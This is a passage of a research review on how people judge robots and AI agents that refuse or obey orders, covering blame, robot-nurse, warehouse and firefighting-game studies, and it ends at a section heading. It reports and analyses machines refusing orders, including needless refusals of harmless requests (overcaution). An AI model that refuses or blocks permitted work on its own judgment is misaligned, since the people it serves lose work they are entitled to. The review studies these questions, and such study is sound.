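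Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), at another laboratory, got different results again. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, 195 undergraduates read a similar trolley story about a railway worker or an AI program. The AI got 44 points of blame on average and the worker 32, and what the agent had done made no difference. This clearly fits pattern A, in which people judge the machine more harshly whether it acts or not. When another 194 students read about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, their judgments depended on whether the agent pushed, not on whether it was human.

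Malle and colleagues can explain why people blame a robot more for holding back in the mine but a pilot more for holding back over the compound. In both cases, people accept a justification from the human that they don't extend to the machine. In the mine, it justifies holding back, because sacrificing someone is terribly hard. People can imagine being in the repairman's place and failing to flip the switch, so they forgive him, but they don't imagine a robot having that trouble. Over the compound, it justifies launching, because the commanders approved the strike, so canceling looks worse for the pilot. Komatsu and colleagues therefore warn that the result in the mine may reflect something special about how people treat humans rather than anything they demand of robots.

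Malle's slides include a test of this. When the story said that the robot struggled with the decision, the gap in blame between robot and human for canceling the strike fell to d = 0.25, from about 0.60 in the ordinary version. So people can give a robot some of the excuse they give a human if the story describes it as struggling with the decision.

The comparison between the mine and the compound is suggestive, but the stories also differ in the weapon, the guilt of the people targeted and the certainty of the outcome. The mine experiments still matter for studying refusal, because refusing an order usually means doing nothing. If people generally blame robots more than humans for inaction, a robot that refuses and lets harm happen may receive extra blame unrelated to its disobedience. In the compound story, this tendency should have increased blame for the machines that cancelled the strike.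 People nevertheless blamed the human pilot more for cancelling, which suggests that the commanders' approval considerably affected how people judged the pilot.

### Equal standards, and rank

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, the published review with the same title as the earlier draft, Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude that people impose the same norms on humans and artificial agents in life-and-death decisions. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) find that people also blame humans and machines in the same way. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. When one agent broke a norm and the other followed it, participants blamed the norm-breaker more, and in the first two studies this effect was no larger or smaller for machines than for humans.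 In the third, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

This result supports the prediction that norms belong to the role and that the double standard should be close to zero. It may still be compatible with the strike experiments, because Meier and colleagues studied agents that act autonomously, so there may have been no commander whose approval could excuse the human. Samples of this size could also easily miss an interaction as small as d = 0.22. The result is good evidence against a large double standard for breaking norms in general, but weak evidence about whether a small one exists for disobeying orders.

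If the chain of command explains why people judge humans and machines differently, giving a machine a rank might change how people treat it. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, tried something similar with 31 people, who played a simple air-traffic control game with a series of artificial teammates. The players held a two-star rank. Each teammate appeared as a human-like or machine-like figure with one, two or three stars, and suggested aircraft routes that the player could accept, reject or ignore. All the teammates made errors at the same rate.

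Players were more likely to accept suggestions from lower-ranking, one-star teammates than from three-star ones. The odds of acceptance were about 1.5 times as high when the teammates were human-like and about 1.7 times as high when they were machine-like. After each round, players also blamed the three-star human-like teammate more for the team's errors than the one-star human-like teammate, by 0.62 points on a scale from 1 to 7. One player explained that they had "expected more from 3-star agents".

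Only the human could refuse in this game, so it shows at most whether people prefer a machine that ranks below them. Even that is doubtful, because the stars on the avatars apparently did not make participants see their teammates as superiors or subordinates. Gall and Stanton asked after every round whether the teammate had seemed like a follower (1) or a leader (7), and the averages for all six teammates lay between 3.75 and 3.95.

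## Human and robot nurses that refuse a doctor's order

In the story used in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023), a doctor orders a nurse to medicate a patient who doesn't want the medicine, and the nurse either complies or refuses. The nurse is human in some versions and a robot in others, so the experiments cover all four cells of the two-by-two test. Unlike the machine in the drone story, the robot nurse receives a direct order, which it openly refuses in some versions.

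### The story and the scale

In 2035, Lena works at a university hospital in Finland. She is either an experienced 35-year-old nurse or an advanced nursing robot. Her job is to follow the chief physician's instructions, and disobeying them might endanger patients' lives. One patient, who is in compulsory treatment, refuses to take a medicine that the physician calls essential. Lena knows, from experience if she is human or from her database if she is a robot, that it isn't strictly necessary. She then either forces the patient to take it or defies the physician and leaves the patient unmedicated.

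Each participant read one version and rated ten statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some were general, such as that the nurse's actions were appropriate, morally right, necessary or inhumane. Others were about the patient, such as that the nurse respected the patient's rights or did what was best for the patient's health. The researchers combined the answers into one score, with higher numbers meaning more approval.

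Five of the ten statements mention the patient, and none mentions the doctor or the order. A participant who thought that Lena had no right to defy a doctor could express this only through the general items. The scale therefore probably measures concern for the patient better than concern about insubordination.

Laakasuo and colleagues avoided the exclusions that complicated the drone experiments. They asked mainly about the act and did not exclude anyone for thinking it senseless to blame a machine, so their sample still includes people who see robots as mere tools.

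### Four experiments

The first experiment, Study 2 in the article, took place in a public library in Espoo with 135 visitors. They approved of refusing the order more than obeying it. They judged the human and robot nurses alike for refusing, but rated the robot about a point lower than the human (B = 0.97) for medicating the patient by force.

Refusing the order improved people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human, a difference of about +1 on the approval scale. The difference would be negative if people expected more obedience from robots than from humans.

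The later experiments each added a variation that might have explained the result away.

| Study | Participants analysed | Added variation | Robot's disadvantage when it used force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 | None | 0.97 |
| 3 | 981 | Competent or incompetent nurse | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 4 | 267 | Patient lives or dies | 0.56 if the patient lives, 0.70 if the patient dies |
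| 5 | 500 | Human or AI chief physician | About 0.7 |

The figure for Study 5 is an estimate because the article reports B = −1.44, which, judging by its standard error, is probably the sum of the gaps under the two kinds of physician. The article also reports 2,150 participants in total, but the samples it describes add up to 2,103 recruited and 1,883 analysed. Neither point affects the conclusion.

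The gap between the robot and the human nurse remained when the story said that colleagues praised the robot for its abilities and great precision, which suggests that people weren't marking it down just because they assumed it was bad at its job. The gap also remained in Study 4, where the patient either stayed the same or died the next day of a sudden illness that the story did not connect with the medicine. Participants approved less of whatever the nurse had done if the patient died, but they rated the robot lower with either outcome, so the gap may not come from a belief that force is more dangerous in a robot's hands.

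In Study 5 the physician who gave the order was sometimes an advanced AI. There was no sign that this narrowed the gap between human and robot nurses (p = .80 for the relevant interaction). The chain-of-command explanation of the drone results suggests that a doctor's authority excuses a human nurse as the commanders' approval excused the pilot. If so, an AI doctor's authority might excuse her less, which would narrow the gap. Perhaps people thought that an AI chief physician has the hospital's authority just as a human would.

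The pattern is fairly solid, though the effect is modest. The small library study gave the largest estimate, as small first studies often do, and about 0.6 to 0.7 points is a better guess at the size of the effect.

### When people prefer a nurse to obey

Study 3 also produced a result that contradicts the idea that people demand more obedience from machines. Participants preferred a competent human nurse to refuse the doctor's order to force medicine on someone. But when the story described her as making constant mistakes, they approved of her more if she obeyed (B = 0.35, p = .012). They preferred the robot to refuse even when it was described as incompetent, and they judged its refusal more leniently than the same refusal by an incompetent human.

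One explanation is that a person has to earn the right to overrule a superior. A nurse with a good record who says the patient can do without the medicine is probably right, whereas one who keeps making mistakes should do as the doctor tells her. It's less clear why this wouldn't also apply to a robot. If anything, a malfunctioning robot that overrules a doctor sounds more alarming than a careless nurse who does so.

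In Laakasuo and colleagues' Study 3, participants rated competent nurses higher than incompetent ones overall, and the size of that advantage did not differ reliably between humans and robots. Only the reversal was specific to the human nurse. The paper's suggestion that an agent's character matters for judgments of humans but not of robots is therefore too strong for this study.

A further experiment, with 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions, fits their suggestion better. It varied whether colleagues liked the nurse. Participants again preferred that the unpopular human nurse obey, while popularity made no detectable difference to their judgments of the robot. But the two descriptions were not equivalent. The unpopular human came late and disliked overtime, while the unpopular robot had batteries that needed constant recharging, which few people would see as an ethical failing.

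Study 4 gives a weaker hint of the same pattern. When the patient died, participants no longer rated the human nurse differently for using force and for refusing, but they still rated the robot lowest when it had used force. So the approval a human gets for refusing seems to depend more on who she is and on the outcome than a robot's does.

### Dislike of force or tolerance of disobedience

The main result could mean that people dislike machines that override a patient, or that they tolerate disobedience more from a robot than from a human. Laakasuo and colleagues mostly take the first reading. They mention the second in a footnote but say they set it aside for simplicity, since the robot that obeys always gets the lowest rating. Their 2019 preprint combined both readings in its subtitle, which the review *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* cites as "humans dislike violations of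 patient autonomy but like robots disobeying orders". The Psychology of Technology Institute, commenting on the preprint, focused on the second reading and suggested that people may find disobedience for the patient's sake more acceptable from a robot than from a human.

The published ratings don't support that last claim in general, because people usually rated the two refusals about the same. The exceptions are the incompetent robot in Study 3 and the robot that defied an AI doctor in Study 5. Participants in Study 5 approved of that robot more than of the disobedient nurses in the other three nurse-doctor pairings taken together.

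Even if people rate robot and human nurses equally for refusing an order, they may be more tolerant of the robot's refusal, depending on how they rate the two for uncontroversial work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a robot 0.5 points below a human for changing a bandage. Equal ratings for refusing would then mean that refusing raised the robot's rating by 0.5 points relative to the human's. If people rated the robot 0.7 points lower for using force, only 0.2 points of that gap would be due to the force. But if they rate the two equally for changing a bandage, equal ratings for refusing show no extra tolerance, and the whole 0.7-point gap is due to the force.

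A version of the story with an ordinary task would have shown which of these readings is closer to the truth, but none of the experiments included one. Without it, a gap when the nurse obeys is consistent with both readings, though later experiments without a doctor's order make dislike of force look more likely.

### Two people giving orders

A deeper problem is that obeying the doctor in this story always means violating the patient's wishes. People who disapprove of the robot that obeys may therefore object to its unthinking obedience, to its use of force on an unwilling person, or to both. To separate these objections, a researcher would also need a version in which the doctor tells the nurse to leave the patient alone.

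| Doctor's order | Nurse leaves the patient alone | Nurse medicates by force |
|---|---|---|
| Medicate the patient | Refuses the doctor, respects the patient | Obeys the doctor, overrides the patient |
| Don't use force | Obeys the doctor, respects the patient | Defies the doctor, overrides the patient |

Laakasuo and colleagues tested only the upper row. If people especially dislike robots using force, they should judge a robot less favourably than a human in both cells on the right. If they especially dislike robots obeying blindly, they should judge the robot less favourably in the upper right cell and perhaps in the lower left too. In the lower right cell, the robot medicates a patient after a doctor has forbidden it, so that cell would also show how people judge an unauthorised action.

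The robot that refuses the doctor's order is complying with the patient, who has said no. Someone who believes that machines exist to serve people can approve of this without giving up the belief, because the robot is siding with the person whose body is at stake, not putting its own judgment above everyone else's. The human nurse also sides with the patient, but nobody starts from the idea that she exists to serve. The result therefore provides little evidence of how people would judge a refusal that no human in the story wanted.

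The wording may add to this. The human nurse "decides" while the robot "calculates", and in the original version the robot's doubts about the medicine come from its "database instructions". A reader could conclude that the doctor's order departs from the robot's programming and that the robot is following its programming when it refuses. Some participants may therefore not have seen the refusal as disobedience.

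Laakasuo and colleagues also note that each participant judged only one nurse, and that people who have to choose explicitly between an obedient robot and a disobedient one might not show the same preference. They suggest studying whether traits such as right-wing authoritarianism predict who wants even bad orders followed, but they don't report such an analysis.

### Thirty residents of care homes

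Before the experiments, an anthropologist on the team interviewed 30 people aged 69 to 97 in nine care homes in southern Finland. The anthropologist read them the version in which the robot medicates the patient by force and asked what they thought of it. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over their own life. Many were so preoccupied with this that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

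Participants disagreed when the interviewer asked how they would feel about a human nurse doing the same thing. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would be knowingly violating the patient's wishes. Many others said they could at least ask a human for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. A 73-year-old woman thought a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. A 91-year-old woman worried that with a robot she wouldn't know whether the doctor had ordered the medicine at all.

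These remarks suggest that people may excuse a human nurse who obeys because they assume she used some judgment, and either questioned the order or would have if it had seemed wrong. They don't assume this about a robot, which several residents described as cold and impossible to negotiate with. On this account, the robot is at a disadvantage because there is no one to talk to, and a robot that queried the order and explained the answer to the patient might do better than either robot in the experiments.

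That is speculative. The residents didn't hear the version in which the robot refuses, so their answers don't show how people feel about refusals, and people who depend on daily care have more reason than most to fear a nurse who won't listen. About two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many were unsure who should ultimately answer for the act but insisted that it wasn't the robot. When the nurse was human, about half gave the nurse some responsibility.

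### A patient's refusal without a doctor's order

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the Finnish story for 524 Portuguese and Brazilian participants. Their version leaves out the doctor's order on the day and the use of force, which are linked in the original. Lena, a nurse or nursing robot who follows medical instructions through an AI system, looks after a patient at home who has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Then she says either that she respects the patient's decision, or that she doesn't accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine.

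Participants again found it more acceptable to respect the patient than to insist, with average ratings of 5.16 and 4.54 out of 7. Soares and colleagues had expected the same pattern as in Finland, but ratings of the human and the robot did not differ, and participants did not judge the robot more harshly than the human for insisting.

This could mean that people mind a robot overriding a patient only when it does so physically. It could equally mean that they mind a robot obeying a doctor's order to override the patient, or that the effect differs between countries. The experiment removed both the physical override and the doctor's order, so it can't show which one produced the gap in Finland. But it provides some evidence that people don't rate robot carers lower in general, which makes it less likely that a general penalty is hiding extra approval for robots that refuse.

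### Approval and trust

Soares and colleagues also asked whether Lena seemed reliable, sincere and honest, and the result was reversed. Participants trusted the insistent carer slightly more than the one who respected the patient's wishes (5.37 against 5.11). They also thought the insistent carer was more competent (5.14 against 4.83) but much less warm (3.39 against 4.88). None of these differences depended reliably on whether the carer was human.

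The difference in trust is small, and it appeared only when Lena had talked about the benefits of the medicine. Trust then averaged 5.54 when she insisted and 5.01 when she gave way. When she had talked about harms, there was no difference. Still, this is a clear case of people approving more of giving way while trusting the agent who insisted at least as much. Perhaps a carer who praises a medicine seems more sincere if she insists than if she drops the subject.

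The Finnish data suggest a similar split. Laakasuo and colleagues measured approval, trust and responsibility, but they left the trust and responsibility results out of the published article and reserved them for another paper. Soares and colleagues summarise those results, presumably from the preprint. According to their summary, participants trusted human nurses more than robot nurses, and trust did not depend on whether the nurse had used force. Participants also held human nurses more responsible, whatever the nurse decided.

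The human nurse who used force lost approval but kept people's trust. The robot that refused got about as much approval as a human who refused, but less trust. People thought worse of a robot that used force than of a human who did the same, though they held the robot less responsible.

The summary in the University of Helsinki's press release *Can robots have morals?* treats acceptance as trust: people accept human nurses who decide on forced medication, "but this trust does not extend to nursing robots". The published experiments measured acceptance of an act. Soares and colleagues report that people trusted the robot less than the human nurse whether or not it used force, and that trust in the robot was no lower when it had.

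The nurse experiments show quite reliably that people approve of a robot's refusal, but they can't show that refusing makes the robot more trusted. People can easily approve of a refusal without trusting the robot more, because one good refusal is weak evidence of how it will handle the next patient, who may really need the medicine.

### The asymmetry effect

Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, gave the name "asymmetry effect" to the finding that people judge some decisions differently when a machine makes them. He argues that a general aversion to machines making moral decisions can't explain the effect, because such an aversion should lower ratings for every decision, including the nurse's refusal. He also cites a sea rescue study in which participants condemned a robot for saving two drunk people who had caused an accident instead of one innocent victim, but accepted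 either choice from a human lifeguard.

The lifeguard case doesn't involve obedience, because nobody tells the robot whom to save. The asymmetry effect is therefore much broader than an obedience double standard, and evidence for it isn't automatically evidence about refusals. People who hold the nursing robot to a higher standard judge it more harshly for obeying, but in another story the same strictness might lead them to judge a robot more harshly for refusing.

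In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) tested when people judge human and AI doctors differently, in eight experiments with 5,837 participants. The patient was unconscious in most of the experiments. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI, rather than a human doctor, made the decision or only recommended it. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept life support on. It also disappeared when the doctor gave a lethal injection or removed a respirator at the patient's demand.

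These experiments help clarify the nurse story because their agent is a doctor making or recommending a decision, not a nurse under orders. The gap between human and machine still appeared, so it doesn't depend on there being an order to obey. It vanished when the patient had asked to die, although the act was at least as drastic. This fits the view that people object to machines taking serious steps without the patient's agreement, and doesn't support the view that they especially like disobedient machines. The nurse result probably also reflects disapproval of force, which happens to favour the robot that refuses.

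The gap in the euthanasia experiments was partly explained by people's beliefs that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. The finding about competence is slightly at odds with the nursing robot result, because that robot was still at a disadvantage when its work was described as excellent. However, one sentence of praise may not be enough to change what people believe about robots. The finding about explanations matches what the care-home residents said about not being able to ask a robot for its reasons. In the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*, Laakasuo says it is "still a scientific mystery" in which decisions and situations the effect emerges.

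## Trust in an obedient robot and in one that refuses an unsafe order

People in the nurse experiments approved of a robot that refused a doctor's order, but they might still hesitate to trust it with the next patient. Briggs and Wasylyshyn asked about trust directly in their warehouse experiment.

### Two robots and an emergency exit

Briggs and Wasylyshyn recruited 60 volunteers through internal email lists at two US Navy centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks. Most were men, and the average age was about 42.

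In the story, a worker tests two robots from a distance to see whether they behave differently. The worker tells each robot to put a pallet in an empty, unused part of the warehouse, and both say "Okay" and do it. The worker then gives each robot an order that would block the emergency exit. One robot says "Okay" and carries it out, and the other refuses, citing safety regulations.

Each participant filled in three trust questionnaires about one robot and then the same three about the other. They also rated each robot's trustworthiness on a single scale. Briggs and Wasylyshyn varied which robot participants rated first, each robot's name and colour, and the order of the questionnaires. Participants could reread the exchanges at any time.

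| Measure | Range | Refusing robot | Obedient robot | Gap as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust (MDMT) | 0–5 | 4.27 | 3.62 | 13% |
| Moral trust (MDMT) | 0–5 | 4.26 | 3.46 | 16% |
| Reliance intention | 1–7 | 4.38 | 2.86 | 25% |
| TPS-HRI, short form | 11 steps | 9.63 | 8.63 | 10% |
| "Trustworthy", single item | 0–5 | 3.75 | 2.84 | 18% |

The refusing robot scored higher on all five measures, and every difference was statistically significant. The TPS-HRI scores seem to run from 1 (0%) to 11 (100%). If so, participants expected the refusing robot to behave in a trustworthy way about 86% of the time, and the obedient one about 76%.

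The largest gap was in reliance intention, mostly because participants rated the obedient robot low. They were clearly reluctant to rely on a robot that blocks emergency exits, but they weren't especially keen to rely on the refusing robot either, since its score of 4.38 was only a little above the midpoint of 4. The gap was widest for statements about difficult work, such as wanting the system's help with a very hard task (2.15 points) or being able to depend on it when the task is hard (2.05 points).

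### Noticing the exit

Competence showed the largest gain of the five MDMT clusters (1.10 points), slightly ahead of ethics (0.99). This makes more sense if people thought the obedient robot hadn't noticed the exit than if they were mainly rewarding the refusing robot for putting safety first. The story doesn't say whether the obedient robot noticed the exit, while the refusing robot says that it did.

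People may therefore have trusted the refusing robot more partly because it noticed the hazard and mentioned it. An obedient robot could do this too, by saying "This will block the emergency exit" and then either putting the pallet there or waiting for the worker to confirm. The experiment didn't include a robot like that, or one that refused without giving a reason.

The TPS-HRI items fit this explanation. The refusing robot's largest advantages by far were on "Provides appropriate information" (4.16 points) and "Provides feedback" (2.69), and a robot that just says "Okay" provides little of either. These two of the 14 items account for about half of the refusing robot's total advantage on the scale. The obedient robot did better on three items, and the remaining nine favour the refusing robot by roughly 1.3 points each.

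An obedient robot that warned about the exit would probably look more competent, but it might also look morally worse. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a virtual partner guided 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, through terrain with hidden explosives, and one went off a few metres ahead. In one mission the partner explained that its sensor had missed the explosive, and its benevolence rating recovered from 3.1 to 3.8 on a 5-point scale. In the other it explained that it had knowingly taken the quicker, riskier route, and its rating fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Similarly, people may forgive a robot more easily for overlooking an emergency exit than for knowingly blocking it.

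### The predictability penalty

The obedient robot scored higher on three TPS-HRI items. Two of them measure obedience itself, so the robot that refused was bound to score lower on them. The difference was 2.18 points on "Perform exactly as instructed" and 1.80 on "Follows directions". These two results don't suggest that anyone minded the disobedience.

The refusing robot scored 0.76 points lower on the third item, "Predictable". Briggs and Wasylyshyn call this a predictability penalty, meaning that people find a robot less predictable for refusing even when they trust it more overall. The penalty is small and uncertain. Individual differences varied widely (the standard deviation was 3.94), and with 55 participants the average is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which wouldn't be significant on its own. But Briggs and Wasylyshyn found a similar penalty in their earlier study, so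 it's probably real.

The wide variation suggests that participants understood the word differently. Someone who wants to know whether a robot will do what it's told would find the obedient one predictable, but someone who wants to know whether it will follow the safety regulations might choose the one that refuses. A worker who knows the regulations well could predict most of that robot's refusals, while a new worker would find them puzzling. If this is right, the penalty should shrink as people learn which orders the robot refuses.

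Two other results also suggest that participants thought the refusing robot still needed supervision, even though they trusted it more. They rated it only 0.15 points higher than the obedient robot on the MDMT's reliability items, a far smaller difference than on any other cluster. They also wished for a good way to monitor the system's decisions about equally for both robots (a difference of 0.02 points). Their reasons may have differed, since an obedient robot will carry out a bad order and a refusing robot may turn down a good one.

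### Other stories with an unsafe order

In the earlier study, *Trusting a Disobedient Robot* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025), the robot also knew something the person giving the order didn't, and participants again trusted the refusing robot more overall. The later experiment mainly tested whether this result held on several trust scales, and it did. However, both studies come from the same researchers, and the later one used a single story.

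Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, provide evidence from elsewhere. They wrote ten short stories in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order, in places such as hospitals, laboratories, warehouses and offices. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot responds in one of three ways:

- It obeys and lifts the crate.
- It gives an empathic refusal, saying it is worried that the lift could harm itself or others.
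- It gives a constructive refusal, saying it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly to move it.

Each of the 54 participants read all ten stories, with the robot's response in each chosen at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 for robots that obeyed, 6.11 for the empathic refusals and 6.20 for the constructive ones. Participants also rated the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic.

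The trust gap in Kuzmenko and Shvai's study is more than half the range of the scale, compared with 18% of the range on the single trust item in the warehouse experiment. One likely reason is the wording. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe the obedient robot as lifting the crate "despite risk of dropping", which gives readers a reason to disapprove, while the warehouse story describes only the robot successfully placing the pallet. Kuzmenko and Shvai's refusals are also unusually appealing, since one expresses concern for people and the other solves the supervisor's problem. No participant rated a plain "no", so we can't separate the trust that came from refusing from the trust that came from the concern or the offer of help. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026), in *Beyond Justification*, also suggest that adding something constructive to a refusal may make a robot seem more trustworthy.

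The sample was also narrow. Participants were 22 on average, most lived in Ukraine, and about 41% had some previous experience of robotics. Kuzmenko and Shvai treat the results as provisional estimates to check with more varied groups. Still, both these participants and the middle-aged US Navy staff preferred the robot that refused, even though the two groups differ considerably.

The design also avoids a weakness of the warehouse experiment, where every participant saw two robots respond to the same order. Seeing the two side by side makes the blocked exit stand out, and participants who learn that the worker is looking for differences can easily guess which difference matters. Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants saw only one response to each order. They would still have seen both obedient and refusing robots over the ten stories, but could compare them only much less directly.

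### Giving the order oneself

The people who rated the warehouse robots knew the refusal was correct because the story told them about the emergency exit. The worker in the story can rely only on what the robot says, and in a real warehouse the worker has to decide whether to keep using the robot.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *When Robots Say No*, put people in roughly the worker's position. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a player's call for help because it was helping someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got the message "I'm busy," and the other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot became available again after 30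 seconds. Players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 at nine points during the game.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by 40% or more in both groups, even though the robot had an excellent reason and half the players knew it. The reason made a difference only later. By the end of the game, players who had heard it trusted the robot almost as much as before, while the others had recovered about half of their lost trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to the rejection and think about the reason afterwards.

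Players also completed the TPS-HRI questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without an explanation and by 5.79 with one. The two drops are nearly the same size, so they are weak evidence that explaining helped, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was significant (p = .047, against p = .090). The difference between the groups' ratings at the end of the game is better evidence (p = .026).

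Trust fell after a refusal in the game, while people trusted the refusing robot more than the obedient one in the warehouse, but the two studies make different comparisons. Webb and colleagues compare trust before and after a refusal. Their game has no robot that abandons the evacuee and comes when called, and players might have trusted such a robot even less once they learned what it had done. Briggs and Wasylyshyn compare two robots after the event and have no earlier ratings. Their refusing robot could have lost trust when it refused, but less than the obedient one lost. They acknowledge this, and predict that a robot that refuses for good reasons will also keep or gain trust better over time.

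The situations also differ. The players' request was harmless, and the robot only postponed it to do something more urgent. The players also needed the help, whereas nobody reading about the warehouse wanted the exit blocked. The game therefore shows that a justified refusal can reduce trust when it frustrates the person judging the robot and they can't see the reason for themselves. It doesn't show that people lose trust in a robot for refusing something dangerous.

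*Trustworthy Conflict Resolution* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) studied conflicts between a robot and its user over how to carry out a task. Participants trusted the robot more when they had more control over the conflict, and the robot's explanations made no significant difference. This is another reason not to assume that people will trust a robot that refuses an order if it explains why, since some may accept the explanation and still want to make the final decision.

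### Discomfort with any disobedience

In the warehouse study, the refusing robots scored higher than the obedient ones on moral trust and on people's willingness to rely on them. People also trusted Kuzmenko and Shvai's refusing robots more than twice as much as their obedient ones. If most people were deeply uncomfortable with disobedient machines, they should have rated the refusing robots lower, so these results are fairly good evidence against widespread discomfort when the danger is obvious.

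The reliance scores from the warehouse allow a rough estimate of how many participants might still have been more willing to rely on the obedient robot. On average, participants rated the refusing robot 1.52 points higher, and the standard deviation of this difference was about 1.55. If the differences follow a normal distribution, which Briggs and Wasylyshyn's statistical check gave no reason to doubt, about 16% of participants, or nine of the 55, favored the obedient robot.

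Those nine didn't necessarily dislike disobedience. Some may have answered carelessly. Others may have reasoned that a robot with no judgment of its own is easier to work with, because the worker always knows who is responsible for checking the exits. Someone could prefer that division of labour without feeling any unease. To distinguish these people from those who find disobedient machines alarming, a researcher would have to ask them, or see whether the same people object to refusals in several stories.

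In Webb and colleagues' study, players answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to robots before the game. Those with more negative personal attitudes trusted the robot less after the game (r = −0.38), although there had been no such relationship before it. Perhaps people who are already wary of robots are less forgiving when one refuses them. But this was the only significant correlation of eight, in a sample of 38, so it could easily be a coincidence.

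Participants in both vignette studies also had nothing at stake. They didn't give the order, miss a deadline because of the refusal or have to leave through the blocked exit. It is easy to admire a principled robot in a story, but real danger might make people value the refusal more, so it isn't clear which way this affects the results. Briggs and Wasylyshyn recommend studies in which participants are more vulnerable to the robot's actions, and measures of whether people choose to rely on it.

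Neither vignette study included a human agent, so these results can't show whether people expect more obedience from robots than from humans. The warehouse ratings would suggest that they do only if a human worker who refused gained more than the 0.91 points the robot gained on the single trust item.

### Needless refusals and missed hazards

The warehouse robot correctly refuses one order. Real robots will sometimes refuse harmless orders, and will sometimes carry out dangerous ones because they fail to detect the danger. All ten of Kuzmenko and Shvai's orders were risky, so their participants didn't rate a needless refusal either. Briggs and Wasylyshyn think such mistakes could make people trust a refusing robot less than one that always obeys. In 2025 they were collecting data on imperfect refusals and testing other tasks and risks, such as damage to the robot.

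A robot could run into this problem without being very bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 orders are dangerous, and that a robot detects 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly refuses only 2% of the harmless ones.

| Order | Robot refuses | Robot obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless (990) | 20 | 970 |

This robot refuses 29 orders, and 20 of the refusals are needless. Someone who works with it will find that about two in three of its refusals are wrong, although it makes the right decision on 98% of orders. This happens because dangerous orders are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more refusals than the real dangers do. The warehouse story gives the opposite impression because one of its two orders is dangerous and the robot's only refusal is correct.

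Whether people should trust this robot less than an obedient one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a needless refusal means moving a pallet by hand, 20 of them may be worth accepting to keep nine emergency exits clear. But people might not weigh the mistakes this way, because a worker notices every needless refusal at once and sees the benefit of a clear exit only if there's a fire. People could then trust the robot less than it deserves, which would be a failure of trust calibration.

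However, people can't always tell when a refusal is needless. A worker at a distance may believe a robot that says the target spot is in front of an emergency exit. Needless refusals would then do little damage to trust until someone checked, and in the meantime people might trust the robot more than they should.

Needless refusals would probably damage performance trust before moral trust. The refusing robot's largest advantage in the warehouse was in competence, which it showed by identifying a real hazard. If the exit had turned out to be a broom cupboard, the same refusal would have shown incompetence. Its advantage in reliability was so small that a few mistakes could reverse it. But people might still think that a robot that made such a mistake meant well. In the experiment with the explosives, the partner that admitted its sensor had failed regained all of its benevolence rating, but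 its ability rating, which had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4, recovered only to 3.0.

People also dislike a needless refusal because it leaves the job undone. In *REX* (2024), an experiment on robots that fail at a task, participants preferred a robot that tried to repair the failure, even if it completed only part of the task, to one that did nothing. One participant said that a robot's inaction "makes the user feel disregarded like their request was not important". People may not react this way when a robot refuses a dangerous order, because they no longer want the job done once they understand the danger.

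Missed hazards could damage trust in a different way. A worker who gives orders to an obedient robot knows that they must check for emergency exits themselves. After seeing a robot refuse to block an exit, the worker may reasonably conclude that the robot checks for exits, and stop looking. If the robot later blocks an exit without comment, the worker will no longer be checking, as they would have been with the obedient robot. They might judge this mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a robot that had never appeared to check for exits.

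Kuzmenko and Shvai warn that excessive refusal erodes trust, but their evidence on this comes from a simulation and not from people. They trained software agents to decide when to refuse a simulated human, whose trust changes according to a formula. In simplified form, it is

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + S − V + E

Here λ is the share of trust that fades at each step, S is a gain when the outcome is safe, V is a loss when the robot causes a safety violation, and E is a gain when the robot explains a refusal. An agent gets E for explaining a refusal even if there was no danger. The formula has no term for the trust people might lose when a refusal turns out to be needless, and that loss could reverse the result.

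## Laboratory studies of robots that protest, and of how a refusal is worded

In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, players could only wait when the robot refused a call for help, but people who give orders can often insist. Several laboratory studies have tested whether they do so when a robot in the same room objects, pleads or cries.

### A robot that pleads for its tower

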